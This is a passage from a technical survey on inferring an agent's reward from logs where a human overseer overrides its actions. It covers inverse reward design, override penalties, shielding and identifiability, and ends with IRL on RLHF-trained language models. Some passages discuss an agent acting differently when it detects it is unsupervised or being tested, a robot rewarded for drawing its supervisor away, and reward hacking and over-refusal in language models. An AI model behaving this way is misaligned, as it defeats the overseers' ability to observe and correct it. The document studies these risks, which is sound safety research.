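Most steps in these records have no intervention, so it matters a great deal how we interpret those steps. Korkmaz and Bıyık argue that an overseer's decision not to intervene means the robot's action was already good enough. The lander that never lands is a counterexample to the stronger claim that not intervening means approval. Its supervisor was attentive and prompt, but its only rule was about descending too fast. Pronovost and colleagues also note that an action may trigger no intervention itself and still lead to a state where one is unavoidable, so the lack of an intervention doesn't show that the action was good.

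Even if an overseer would object to anything bad enough, their silence is weaker evidence of approval when objecting takes more effort. In the model from *MILE*, a supervisor who values the detour 2 units above the ward stays silent 16% of the time if objecting takes 1 unit of effort, but 84% of the time if it takes 3. If stopping the robot means leaving a patient's bedside, silence shows only that the supervisor's objection was probably smaller than the effort of leaving.

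Inattention also makes silence less informative. Suppose the effort is 1 and the designer wants to know whether the supervisor's gap is 2 (a real objection) or 0 (indifference). A supervisor who always watches stays silent with probability 0.16 if the gap is 2 and 0.84 if it is 0, so each silent ward trip favours indifference by 5.3 to one. If the supervisor misses half the trips at random, the ratio falls to 1.6 to one, though ten silent trips would still favour indifference by about 100 to one.

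But people don't usually lose attention independently on each trip. They go on breaks or look after another ward. If the supervisor instead misses half of all shifts entirely, ten silent trips in one shift favour indifference by only 1.2 to one. In this model, even an indifferent supervisor who was watching would step in now and then, so a long silence is mainly evidence that the supervisor was away, and more silent trips in that shift lower the ratio further.

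Unnoticed lapses also distort what a designer infers from the interventions that do occur. If the supervisor with a gap of 2 misses half the ward proposals, the override rate falls from 84% to 42%. A designer who knows that the effort is 1 but assumes full attention would infer a gap of 0.8.

Pronovost and colleagues tested missed interventions in Lunar Lander. When the supervisor missed 90% of the steps that called for a stop, RLIF's success rate fell from 66% to 45%, while RIFT's was 99%. When the supervisor missed 99% of them, RLIF's success rate fell to 20%, while RIFT's was 95%. In theory, an avoidance method might tolerate such misses because an action that the supervisor stops one time in ten still carries a penalty, so the face of intervention-free policies does not change. Misses can still distort the estimate of how strongly the supervisor objects, because it depends on the intervention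 rate.

Delay was more damaging to RLIF. When each stop came 32 steps late, its success rate fell from 62% to 1%, while RIFT's stayed at 99%. RIFT's figures are reassuring for someone training a lander, but RIFT got much of its information from the prior policy, so RLIF's results better show what can be learned from the interventions alone.

In the hospital, a delay can cause the override to be logged against the wrong action. If the supervisor takes three seconds to react to the robot entering the ward, the robot may already be passing the nurses' desk when the override takes effect. A designer who reads silence as approval would conclude that the supervisor accepts trips into the ward but dislikes the desk. The display that Cai and colleagues use reduces this problem by giving the overseer a second's warning. But it also means that each silence applies to the whole predicted path, so the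 designer learns that the overseer found the path tolerable but not which steps they would have changed.

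## Designing a reward after seeing only supervised behaviour

An engineer writing a reward function for the hospital robot will usually train the robot on one version, watch what it does, then change the weights and retrain it until it behaves well. If the supervisor was on duty throughout, the engineer has seen only behaviour that the supervisor had already corrected, so the reward function may have passed these trials because of the supervisor.

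### A proxy reward as evidence

The engineer faces a reward design problem, a term that *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes from Satinder Singh and colleagues. The problem consists of a true reward function r*, an environment M with no reward attached, a set of candidate proxy rewards, and a model of the agent, π(ξ | r̃, M), which gives the probability of each trajectory ξ when the agent pursues the proxy r̃. The engineer cannot write r* down but can recognise good behaviour, and tries to choose the proxy that leads the agent to earn the most true reward in M.

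Inverse reward design works back from the chosen proxy to the true reward. It assumes that the engineer chose the proxy for the behaviour it produced in training, so a proxy is likely to the extent that this behaviour was truly good:

P(r̃ | r*, M) = exp(β G(r̃, r*)) / Σ exp(β G(r̃′, r*)), with the sum over all candidate proxies r̃′.

Here G(r̃, r*) is the expected true return of the trajectories that r̃ produces in M. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the engineer picks a good proxy, and at β = 0 the choice is random. Multiplying this likelihood by a prior over r* gives the posterior. In the paper, the robot uses this method to infer its own reward function, but a designer who inherits the engineer's choice can do the same.

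The original formula integrates over a continuous range of proxies. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) use the finite sum in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, and point out that the inference depends only on the behaviour that the proxies produce. If two proxies lead to the same behaviour in training, the engineer had no reason to prefer either.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld called Lavaland, where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, so a proxy that ignored lava worked well there. The test maps were 5% lava. A robot that took the proxy literally would cross the lava whenever that was shorter. A second robot inferred a distribution over true rewards, in which a heavy penalty for lava was as plausible as none, and planned for the worst case among samples from it. It avoided the lava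 reliably when the map labelled each type of terrain. The method still helped when the robot received only 50 raw numbers per square, but it did worse when the engineer had defined the proxy on the output of a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava. A robot that plans for the worst case would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

### Putting the overseer into the likelihood

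The engineer in Lavaland judges what the robot does alone. With an overseer, the engineer judges executed behaviour, so G must be replaced by

G_exec(r̃, r*) = the expected true return of the trajectories that π_exec produces,

where π_exec is the executed policy that results when the overseer's modification rule acts on an agent trained on r̃. The rest of the formula stays the same. Suppose the overseer is so thorough that all n proxies lead to the same executed behaviour. They then all have the same true return g, and

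P(r̃ | r*, M) = exp(βg) / (n exp(βg)) = 1/n,

whatever r* is. The posterior equals the prior, and the engineer's choice carries no information about the true reward.

This assumes the engineer looked only at executed behaviour. An engineer who also counted overrides could prefer proxies that needed fewer of them, and the choice would again be informative. The designer also needs to know what the overseer would have done under the proxies the engineer rejected, and how the agent's learning algorithm responds to overrides.

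One of the approximations in the original paper can hide the problem. Summing over proxies takes a lot of computation because each one requires a new planning calculation, so the approximation treats the chosen proxy as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produced and runs ordinary IRL on them. This compares the behaviour with every trajectory the robot could have taken, instead of with the behaviour of every other proxy. If the supervisor blocks the ward under all the proxies, the exact formula leaves the prior unchanged, but the approximation treats the resulting behaviour as β demonstrations of avoiding the ward and infers that ward trips are bad. Under a fixed mask, a designer can prevent this by comparing the behaviour only with trajectories the mask permits.

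### Twenty-one proxies

Suppose an engineer with β = 0.5 chose one of 21 proxies, and the designer starts with even odds on two hypotheses about the true reward. The hospital figures are again illustrative. Under hypothesis 1, disturbing patients is very bad. The chosen proxy keeps the robot out of the ward and earns a true return of 10, while the other 20 send it through the ward and earn −20 each. Under hypothesis 2, the patients don't mind, and all 21 proxies earn 10 each.

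If the engineer ran the trials without a supervisor, the choice has a probability of 1/(1 + 20e⁻¹⁵), or almost 1, under hypothesis 1 and 1/21 under hypothesis 2. The choice therefore favours hypothesis 1 by 21 to one and raises the designer's belief in it from 50% to 95%.

Now suppose a supervisor turned every ward trip into a detour. Under hypothesis 1, the other 20 proxies then earn 9, because the corrections take only a little time. The probability of the choice is 1/(1 + 20e⁻⁰·⁵) = 0.076, 1.6 times the 0.048 under hypothesis 2. Belief in hypothesis 1 rises only to 62%. A designer who knew about the trials but not about the supervisor would still report 95%.

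The supervisor has shrunk the difference between the proxies from 30 to 1, which has the same effect on the inference as dividing β by 30. Mindermann and colleagues measure how informative a choice of proxy will be, on average, by its mutual information with the true reward. It takes one bit to settle which of two equally likely hypotheses is true. By this measure, the engineer's choice provides 0.86 bits without a supervisor and about 0.0025 bits with one.

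If the designer is considering removing the supervisor, a third hypothesis matters more. The chosen proxy may be the harmful one, earning −20 without a supervisor and 9 with one, while the other 20 proxies earn 10 either way.

| Starting from even odds | Belief after unsupervised trials | Belief after supervised trials |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 against hypothesis 2 | 95% | 62% |
| Hypothesis 3 against hypothesis 2 | About 1 in 3 million | 38% |

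Supervised trials are only very weak evidence against hypothesis 3, whereas unsupervised trials would practically rule it out, since even a fairly careless engineer would notice a loss of 30.

Combining several choices helps, but it also compounds the error of ignoring the overseer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) has engineers write a separate proxy for each environment, then multiplies the likelihoods. In user studies with gridworlds and a robot arm, this took people 51% less time on average than writing one reward function for all the environments, and the resulting rewards had 70% less regret in new environments. Suppose engineers at three supervised hospitals independently made the choice described above. The correct odds for hypothesis 1 would be 1.6³, or about four to one. A designer who ignored the supervisors would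 calculate 21³, or more than 9,000 to one.

### What the reward should do about overrides

A designer who trains a new robot under supervision must decide how its training should treat overrides. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, lists four ways to record a step on which a safety mechanism changed the agent's action. The first stores the executed action with the reward it earned, which leaves out the override. The second stores the proposed action with whatever followed, which treats the overseer as part of the environment. The third stores the proposed action with a penalty, and the fourth stores both the penalised proposal and the executed action.

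Leaving overrides out of the reward function keeps it focused on the task and, for some algorithms, removes the agent's incentive to avoid or disable the overseer. But the agent may then learn nothing from being blocked. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared agents after removing the shield that had filtered their actions during training. Agents that had received no feedback about blocked actions had not learned the safety constraints. They performed worse and committed more violations than agents trained without a shield.

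Making the overseer part of the environment has the best theoretical support. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that an agent trained through a perfect filter can reach the best safe return if the same filter stays in place. The designer can also build the filter once and reuse it for any number of tasks, as long as the dynamics and the definition of failure don't change. The drawback, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) had already noted, is that the agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe proposals, because the shield turns each one into a safe action. The shield must therefore stay on after training.

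Penalties give the agent a reason to stop making such proposals. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes two common kinds: a constant penalty for each correction, and a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. A penalty alone neither enforces safety during training nor maximises the true reward. A penalty combined with a filter should lead to a policy that is safe and optimal, because the agent can get the same result without the penalty by proposing the safe action itself. In the experiments in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, agents learned better with a penalty of 100 for each blocked action.

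The penalty changes what the robot's proposals reveal, however. If the supervisor always replaces the ward (c) with the detour (b) and each override costs the robot p, then

Q(s, c) = Q(s, b) − p.

If the supervisor replaces every ward trip with the detour, a Boltzmann robot's log-odds of proposing the detour over the ward are p/σ, whatever the ward is worth. A later designer who reads these proposals as a dislike of the ward would be measuring the penalty p, which an earlier designer chose. If the supervisor replaces only nine ward trips in ten, the ward's advantage changes from 1.95σ to 0.1 × 1.95σ − 0.9p, so a penalty of only about 0.22σ cancels it. The robot would then propose the ward no more often than the detour, although its task reward still strongly favours the ward.

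A penalty for overrides also makes the supervisor's standard part of the robot's reward. If a supervisor turns the robot back when it is carrying blood to an operating theatre, the robot learns to avoid the ward even in an emergency. *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (2024) tries to limit this damage by training an agent both to maximise a proxy reward and to value corrected actions above the alternatives by a fixed margin. The proxy and the person are usually wrong in different situations, so each can reduce the effect of the other's mistakes. This would not correct the supervisor's mistake about the blood if the robot's proxy reward scored every delivery the same.

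The right size for a penalty depends on what else guides the agent. Pronovost and colleagues balance their penalty against staying close to an existing policy, and in their simulations the relative weight could vary by a factor of ten or more and still give near-optimal results. The hospital robot's task reward conflicts with the penalty, so a small change in p can reverse the robot's choice.

### An early test of penalties

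In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) combined penalties with blocking in three Atari games. A person watched each agent learn for about four and a half hours and blocked any action about to cause an outcome the researchers had declared catastrophic, such as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong. The system took a safe action instead and replaced the agent's reward with a penalty. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over permanently.

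This prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, it reduced them by a factor of 50, but the agent found situations that the network misclassified.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that were penalised for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the rate did not appear to approach zero in any game. In Pong, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in an episode, so too small a penalty does not explain the remaining catastrophes. The researchers blame catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it had learned as it continues to train. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept moving between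 one in a billion and three in ten.

The blocked Pong agent kept proposing a catastrophic action about once in 100 episodes. It stopped completely only when the researchers switched off both its learning and its randomness. Because they counted proposals, they could estimate how many catastrophes the agent would have caused without the blocking, which they could not have done from executed actions alone.

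A penalty that works also makes overrides rare, which leaves less data for learning the overseer's standard. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the network needed about 120 catastrophes, so collecting them would take about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, they occurred in only about one observation in 100,000, and collecting 120 would have taken 110 days.

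### Patching a learned reward

A designer may already have a reward function learned from demonstrations and want to change it only where somebody objected. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose leaving the learned model frozen and subtracting local patches from its output:

r_new(s) = r₀(s) − λS(s), kept between 0 and a fixed maximum,

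S(s) = Σ ηⱼ exp(−‖z(s) − cⱼ‖² / 2hⱼ²), capped at 1, with the sum over patches j.

Here r₀ is the learned reward, λ sets the overall scale, and z(s) is the short list of numbers the model uses to represent state s. Each patch has a width hⱼ, a strength ηⱼ and a centre cⱼ taken from a state that somebody flagged. (The full formula divides the sum among several sub-models.) Before accepting a patch, the system checks whether it would lower the reward for demonstrated behaviour that should be preserved. If so, the system narrows or rejects the patch.

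In a simulation of eight four-legged robots sharing corridors, patches for a rule about keeping apart reduced collisions from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot. Malomgré and Simoens also compared patches with penalties applied at every step where a robot broke the rule. When the collision rate was matched at 0.90, the robots completed more of their task with patches (3.83) than with a strict penalty (3.03) or a graded one (3.63).

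The results were less favourable in a second setting, a simulated walker called Ant, where the rules conflicted with both the demonstrations and the task. Patches raised the return from 2.89 to 5.22 but reduced the violation rate only from 88.4% to 80.2%. Strict checking at every step cut the violation rate to 1.9%, but the walker barely moved and its return fell to 0.20. Most of these runs stopped about halfway through the planned training, so the comparison is preliminary.

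An override could supply a patch, because it marks something as wrong without requiring anyone to score everything else. The patched reward would then reflect some of what the supervisor knew, even after the supervisor had gone. But all the corrections in these experiments came from programmed rules, and nobody has tested the method with human review. If the supervisor wrongly turned back the robot carrying blood, a patch would lower the reward for that trip and for any that the model represents similarly. The mistake would show up only if the protected examples included an urgent delivery. Patches can also only reduce a reward, so they cannot record that the supervisor chose the detour because it was better than waiting. Malomgré and Simoens stress that patching does not guarantee that the agent obeys the rule.

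### Keeping or removing the overseer

A designer who keeps the overseer deploys the same system that was tested in the trials. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a competitive touchdown game, calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the robot has learned to cooperate with that filter and avoid unnecessary overrides. However, the theoretical guarantee requires a perfect filter, so it does not cover a robot with an approximate learned filter, like the one in *FAITH*.

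The 21 proxies illustrate how much removing the supervisor could reduce the return. After supervised trials, the designer gives hypothesis 3 a probability of 38% against hypothesis 2. Removing the supervisor would then earn 0.38 × (−20) + 0.62 × 10, or about −1.5 on average, compared with 9.6 under supervision, so the designer should be willing to pay up to 11 to keep the supervisor. After unsupervised trials, the expected return is 10 with or without the supervisor, so paying for one would be a waste.

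Scores from supervised trials can conceal how well an agent performs without supervision. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) studies agents whose training software replaced actions that broke a set of rules inferred from the agents' own behaviour. It attributes the resulting score to the policy and the rules together, and retests the same saved policies with the replacement switched off. It argues for reporting both scores, because the combined score understates how much the rules harm the learned policy, while the policy's own score makes the rules look uniformly harmful.

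Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a more general argument for caution in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They treat a proxy as a message about the true reward that can convey only the information the engineer put into it. A choice among 21 proxies conveys at most 4.4 bits, however good the trials. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed proxy based on outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still produces valuable results. The theorem concerns limits on capability, so it does not directly cover an overseer who blocks particular actions. But an overseer also restricts what an agent can do with a bad proxy, and that restriction ends when the overseer leaves.

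The main reasons to remove the overseer are the time oversight takes and the mistakes the overseer makes. Saunders and colleagues calculated that watching an agent through the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge would take a person at least a year. In Pong, an easier game, they could replace the person with a network, which also blocked every catastrophe by agents it had not been trained on, including one rewarded for causing catastrophes. The hospital's supervisor is harder to replace, because a model trained on the robot's log to imitate the supervisor would not have the camera feed. It would also repeat the supervisor's mistakes, so the robot carrying blood would still have to take the detour.

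## Data that can separate the agent's reward from the oversight

Resolving most of these ambiguities takes different kinds of data, rather than a longer log of the same robot under the same supervisor. The easiest kind to collect requires only a change to the logging software, while the hardest requires retraining many robots. The hospital figures are again illustrative.

### Recording what the agent proposed

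If a log stores each proposal next to the executed action, the designer doesn't have to undo the supervisor's changes. If the agent is a computer program, the log can also store the policy's probabilities for all the actions. The designer can then calculate the log-odds of the detour over the ward from a single entry of (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) as −1.95, without sampling error.

A designer who has kept the policy itself can also run it on recorded situations afterwards to see what it would propose, without anything taking effect. If the policy has a memory, like those of the drones that Conrad and colleagues studied, the designer has to replay everything that came before each situation, including the stretches when somebody else was in control.

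Replay can even offer the robot an action that a mask had always removed, but a robot that has never entered the ward may not know the value of going there. Agents trained through a filter may not distinguish between proposals that the filter turns into the same action. Recorded proposals are therefore direct evidence of the agent's preferences only if the agent has learned what each action leads to and has not adapted its proposals to the overseer.

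### Two overseers with unknown rates

Older logs often don't record proposals but cover several supervisors. Suppose two supervisors oversee the robot in the corridor. Each changes some ward trips into detours, at an unknown rate, and changes nothing else. The robot enters the ward on 7% of visits under the strict supervisor and on 42% under the lenient one, and it waits on 20% of visits under both.

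The robot must propose the ward at least as often as it enters, so the proposed share of c is between 0.42 and 0.80. The share of b is at most 0.38. The robot therefore prefers the ward to the detour by at least log(0.42/0.38) = 0.10 units of σ. The designer could not have inferred this preference from the strict supervisor's log alone.

The evidence here comes entirely from the lenient supervisor's log, which contains more ward trips than detours. A supervisor who only turns ward trips into detours cannot have created that lead. Pooling equal numbers of visits from the two logs would hide the lead, because the combined shares are 24.5% for the ward and 55.5% for the detour. In 1,000 visits under the lenient supervisor, ward trips lead by only about 40, with a standard error of 28, so the designer would need about 2,000 visits for the lead to reach two standard errors.

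This bound applies to both logs only if the robot proposes the same actions under both supervisors. If it can tell who is on duty, 0.42 is a lower limit on its ward proposals only during the lenient supervisor's shifts. If the proposals are the same, the rate at which one supervisor stops ward trips can be used to calculate the other's. For example, if the lenient supervisor stops 40% of ward trips, the proposed share is 0.42/0.6 = 0.70, so the strict supervisor stops 90%.

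### Availability as an instrument

Chance variation in how much a supervisor can do also helps correct cost estimates distorted by hidden information. For example, suppose the earlier robot always proposes crossing the ward. An emergency occurs on half of all visits, crossing costs 10 in an emergency and 0 otherwise, and the detour costs 2. On quiet shifts the supervisor diverts the robot in every emergency. On busy shifts the supervisor also covers another ward and diverts the robot in only half of the emergencies. Nobody records the emergencies.

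| | Share of visits with a crossing | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet shifts | 0.50 | 1 |
| Busy shifts | 0.75 | 3 |

Per visit, busy shifts have 0.25 more crossings and a cost that is 2 higher. Dividing gives 2/0.25 = 8, exactly how much worse crossing is than the detour in an emergency. Comparing the costs of different proposals could not give this figure, because that comparison covered only the calm visits on which the supervisor let the robot through.

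Statisticians call a source of variation like this an instrument. It has to meet four conditions:

- It changes which actions take effect.
- Given the recorded state, it is unrelated to the hidden causes of the outcome.
- It affects the outcome only through the executed action. This fails if patients also get help sooner on quiet shifts.
- It pushes the executed actions in one direction only, so the supervisor never stops a crossing on a busy shift that they would have allowed on a quiet one.

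The second condition is the hardest to satisfy, because emergencies are one reason shifts get busy. If emergencies occur on 60% of visits during busy shifts and 40% during quiet ones, the same division gives 28 instead of 8.

### Suspending oversight at random

A hospital could create better variation by switching off oversight on randomly chosen visits. Every action executed on those visits is the robot's own, so the designer doesn't need to know the modification rule. With 100 such visits, the designer can estimate the 70% share for c with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100) = 0.046. The same precision would take about 3,100 supervised visits, even if the designer knew the override rate was 90%.

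Because a lottery chooses which visits go unsupervised, emergencies are as common on those visits as on supervised ones. Unsupervised crossings in the emergency example would therefore show their true average cost of 5. The designer could also work out the supervisor's whole rule, the matrix K, by comparing supervised with unsupervised visits at three junctions. This works if the supervisor treats proposals the same way at all three and the robot's proposed shares there are linearly independent. The designer can then use K to interpret older logs.

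Suspending oversight is dangerous. In the emergency example, suspending it for a hundred visits would send the robot through the ward during about 50 emergencies. The hospital could suspend oversight only where the worst outcome is tolerable, but the designer would then learn about the robot's choices only in those places. A milder option is to let more proposals through. If the supervisor stopped 80% of ward trips instead of 90%, the standard error from 1,000 visits with a known rate would fall from 0.08 to 0.055.

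An agent that can tell when it is unsupervised may also act differently on suspended visits from how it proposes to act under supervision. If it recognises the suspension as a test, its behaviour may not match what it would do after the supervisor has left for good. Drawing the lottery after the robot has submitted its proposal prevents the proposal from depending on the draw, but suspending oversight for whole shifts does not.

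Suppose the supervisor is absent on one shift in a hundred and otherwise stops nine ward trips in ten. Each trip that goes through multiplies the odds that the supervisor is absent by ten. After two in a row the odds are about even, and after three they are about ten to one. If the log contains the agent's proposals, the designer can check whether the agent responds to this evidence by comparing its proposals on supervised and suspended visits.

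Briefly suspending oversight also doesn't undo what the agent has already learned. A robot that has learned to allow for its supervisor would propose the ward no more often during the suspension, so seeing the 70% would require retraining the robot without the supervisor.

### Watching the agent in several environments

Even a perfect record of proposals from one building does not resolve the shaping ambiguity. The record may also leave out choices that never arise there. Amin and Singh call this second problem experimental unidentifiability, because further experiments can remove it.

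In the first setting, an experimenter can set every transition probability and observe the agent's optimal policy each time. The agent's reward depends only on its state. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between staying in one and moving to its partner. Each round eliminates half the candidates until only the best state is left, and the same procedure finds the worst.

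In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The α at which the agent switches between the two determines that state's reward on a scale from worst to best. The experimenter can search for all these values at once, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 1%, about 21 experiments are enough.

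An overseer could easily make this procedure fail, because every answer is final. If the overseer changes "move" to "stay" in an early round, the procedure may eliminate the best state, and no later experiment restores it.

Experimenters usually have only a limited list of environments, so Amin and Singh propose choosing at each step the environment guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions. Using more than one environment is important. In their simulated mazes, where rewards ranged from 0 to 10, the best estimate from any single maze was still wrong by more than 5 somewhere.

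For Boltzmann agents, two environments can be enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that behaviour in one environment leaves one free number v(s) per state. If two experts share a reward function, then

R(s, a) = σ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = σ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

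This gives |S| × |A| equations for the 2|S| unknown values. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is determined up to an added constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 2|S| − 1. Two identical environments give a rank of only |S|, so the second adds nothing. They also warn that small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can change the rank. This especially matters for overseen agents, because their logs contain few examples of what a blocked action leads to.

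They also prove that if part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state, no number of experts can determine the reward up to a constant. The supervisors' rota could be such a variable. Suppose the robot's reward includes a bonus of 5 whenever no supervisor is on duty. As long as the robot cannot influence the rota, the bonus affects none of its choices in any building. If it later finds a way to call the supervisor elsewhere, the bonus gives it a reason to do so, and observers could not have predicted this from its past behaviour.

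### Choosing the environments

Each new environment takes time and demonstrations, so it helps to choose well. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner picks an environment from a fixed list and receives demonstrations in it. It first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment in which the expert's behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

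In simulations with 100 random mazes, a version without the initial cycle needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as plain cycling did with 100. This version often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert who cannot reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the ordinary squares are worth the same. Similarly, locking a hospital's wards could be a good way to learn how a robot values the corridors.

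The guarantee that Villin and colleagues prove also covers environments outside the list, but adds an error term for aspects of the reward that no environment on the list reveals. More demonstrations do not reduce this term. If the ward is closed in every building on the list, the robot's behaviour there gives no information about a building where the ward is open. In a test on 1,000 new environments, the worst-case loss after 100 demonstrations was 0.126 with active choice from a varied list of ten, 0.196 with cycling through that list and 0.244 with a single environment.

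### Changing the supervisor instead of the building

Changing the supervisor is cheaper than building another hospital, but the results above assume that the expert works out its best policy anew in each environment. A Q-learner that updates on executed actions ignores overrides, so in the long run it proposes the same actions under every supervisor it learns with. The designer therefore learns no more about its reward from a second supervisor than from a second copy of the same environment.

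Suppose instead that the robot retrains under each supervisor and takes overrides fully into account. Each supervisor then changes where its proposals lead, as a new building would. But an override also replaces the reward of the proposed action with the reward of the executed one, and this turns out to preserve the shaping ambiguity. If the supervisor executes i with probability K(i, a) when the robot proposes a, a shaped reward function gives the proposal

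Σᵢ K(i, a) [R(s, i) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′) | s, i]] = R_K(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E_K[Φ(s′) | s, a],

where the subscript K marks averages over the supervisor's replacements. The right-hand side is the unshaped reward plus a shaping term for the supervised environment. A robot with the shaped reward and one with the original reward therefore make the same proposals under every such supervisor. To tell them apart, the designer has to change what the executed actions lead to.

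Emergency stops that end the run without further reward can help separate the agent's reward from the oversight, because an agent that allows for them discounts the future more heavily. Rolland and colleagues show that behavior under two discount factors in the same environment can determine the reward up to a constant. The actions' consequences must vary enough that the differences between their transition matrices, stacked together, have rank |S| − 1.

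Changing the replacement rate does help when an agent always takes its best option, because its choices otherwise reveal only the order of its preferences. Suppose the ward is worth 10 to the robot, waiting 6 and the detour 0, with later gains included and held fixed. If the supervisor turns ward trips into detours with probability α, proposing the ward is worth 10(1 − α). The robot should switch to waiting when α passes 0.4, which shows that the value of waiting lies 60% of the way from the detour's value to the ward's. The override makes proposing the ward a gamble between the ward and the detour, like one of Amin and Singh's gambles. Testing seven well-chosen rates would locate the switch to within 1%, but the robot would have to learn each rate before its choice was informative.

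### Calibrating on known rewards

All these methods need some model of how the agent turns rewards into proposals. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) use examples instead. They collect behaviour from many tasks whose rewards they know, and train a neural network to predict the reward of any state from that behaviour. Most of their simulated robot-arm experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 scored states.

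In one experiment, the task was to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the demonstrations showed only reaching towards the goal. On average, robots closed 82% of the distance to the goal when trained on the inferred rewards and 90% when trained on the true reward. Methods that imitated the demonstrations made no progress. The reward-inference method handled systematic errors much better than random ones, as long as different goals still led to different behaviour. Whether a designer can recover proposals from executed actions depends on the same condition.

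A designer could apply this to an overseen agent by training many robots on known reward functions under the same supervisor, then learning to predict the reward from the log. The designer would not need the matrix K or a theory of how the robot responds to overrides. But the behaviour must come from the same distribution in training and in use, so the designer would have to start again if the supervisor or learning algorithm changed.

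The method also can't recover information missing from the log. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, its prediction approaches the average reward among tasks that could have produced the observed behaviour. If staff always lock the ward, and the ward is worth 10 to half the training robots and −10 to the other half, the method will predict 0, which is wrong for every robot.

The other obstacle is the amount of data required. The main setup amounts to 128,000 demonstrations, which a program could supervise but a person could not. Reducing the data hurt performance on the pick-and-place task. When the demonstrations circled a point away from the goal, cutting the data from 1,280 tasks with 10,000 scored states each to 80 tasks with 100 each lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.02.

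### Keeping a set of possible rewards

When the data fit more than one reward function, the designer can keep all of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit ε on how far its behaviour falls short of the best possible. The method keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator is within its limit.

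The method uses only the frequencies of executed actions, so it can treat a robot and its supervisor as one demonstrator. It can narrow down the reward the designer wants without anyone knowing which of the two chose each action. Suppose the designer scores the detour at 0, waiting at −1 and the ward at an unknown w. The hospital is confident that, under either of the two supervisors from earlier, the robot loses at most 1 per visit compared with always taking the best action.

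| | Lowest possible w | Highest possible w |
|---|---|---|
| Strict supervisor (7% ward trips) | −11.4 | 0.86 |
| Lenient supervisor (42% ward trips) | −1.90 | 1.38 |
| Both | −1.90 | 0.86 |

The strict supervisor's robot seldom enters the ward, so it would lose a lot if the ward were very valuable. The lenient supervisor's robot enters often, which rules out a very harmful ward. A cautious designer can therefore choose the detour for an unsupervised robot without settling on a value of w. Taking the detour gives up at most 0.86, while going through the ward could turn out 1.90 worse than the detour.

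If the hospital is too confident when it declares the limits, the method may discard the true reward. Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of possible rewards. They also prove that this set can come close to the right one even without a near-optimal demonstrator, if the imperfect ones cover enough of the alternatives. In some cases they construct, the set is almost exactly right, but two common ways of picking a single reward, one based on likelihood and one on rankings, stay wrong by a fixed amount. A constant reward remains in the set unless something else rules it out, so a designer who needs a single reward function must add another criterion.

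### Inferring what a language model was trained to do

Researchers have begun to use IRL on language models, treating the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. Developers often adjust a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it to write responses that score well on a reward model fitted to people's preferences. An auditor may have copies of the model from before and after this training, but not the reward model.

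Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, infer the missing reward from how the training changed the model. If π₀ is the earlier model and π_E the later one, standard RLHF theory implies

R(x, y) = β log [π_E(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x,

for prompt x and response y, where β sets how strongly training discouraged departures from the earlier model. The method shows a neural network one response from the later model and four from the earlier one, and trains it to pick out the former. The score it learns to assign is an estimate of the reward, up to scale and the term in x.

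Beigi and colleagues tested the method on five known reward models. The rank correlation between inferred and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, although they claim at least 0.89 throughout in their introduction. New models trained on the inferred rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the originals, where 50% would mean the judge had no preference. The method then splits the inferred reward into features to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in ways that don't improve its responses, such as padding. Penalising the suspect features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

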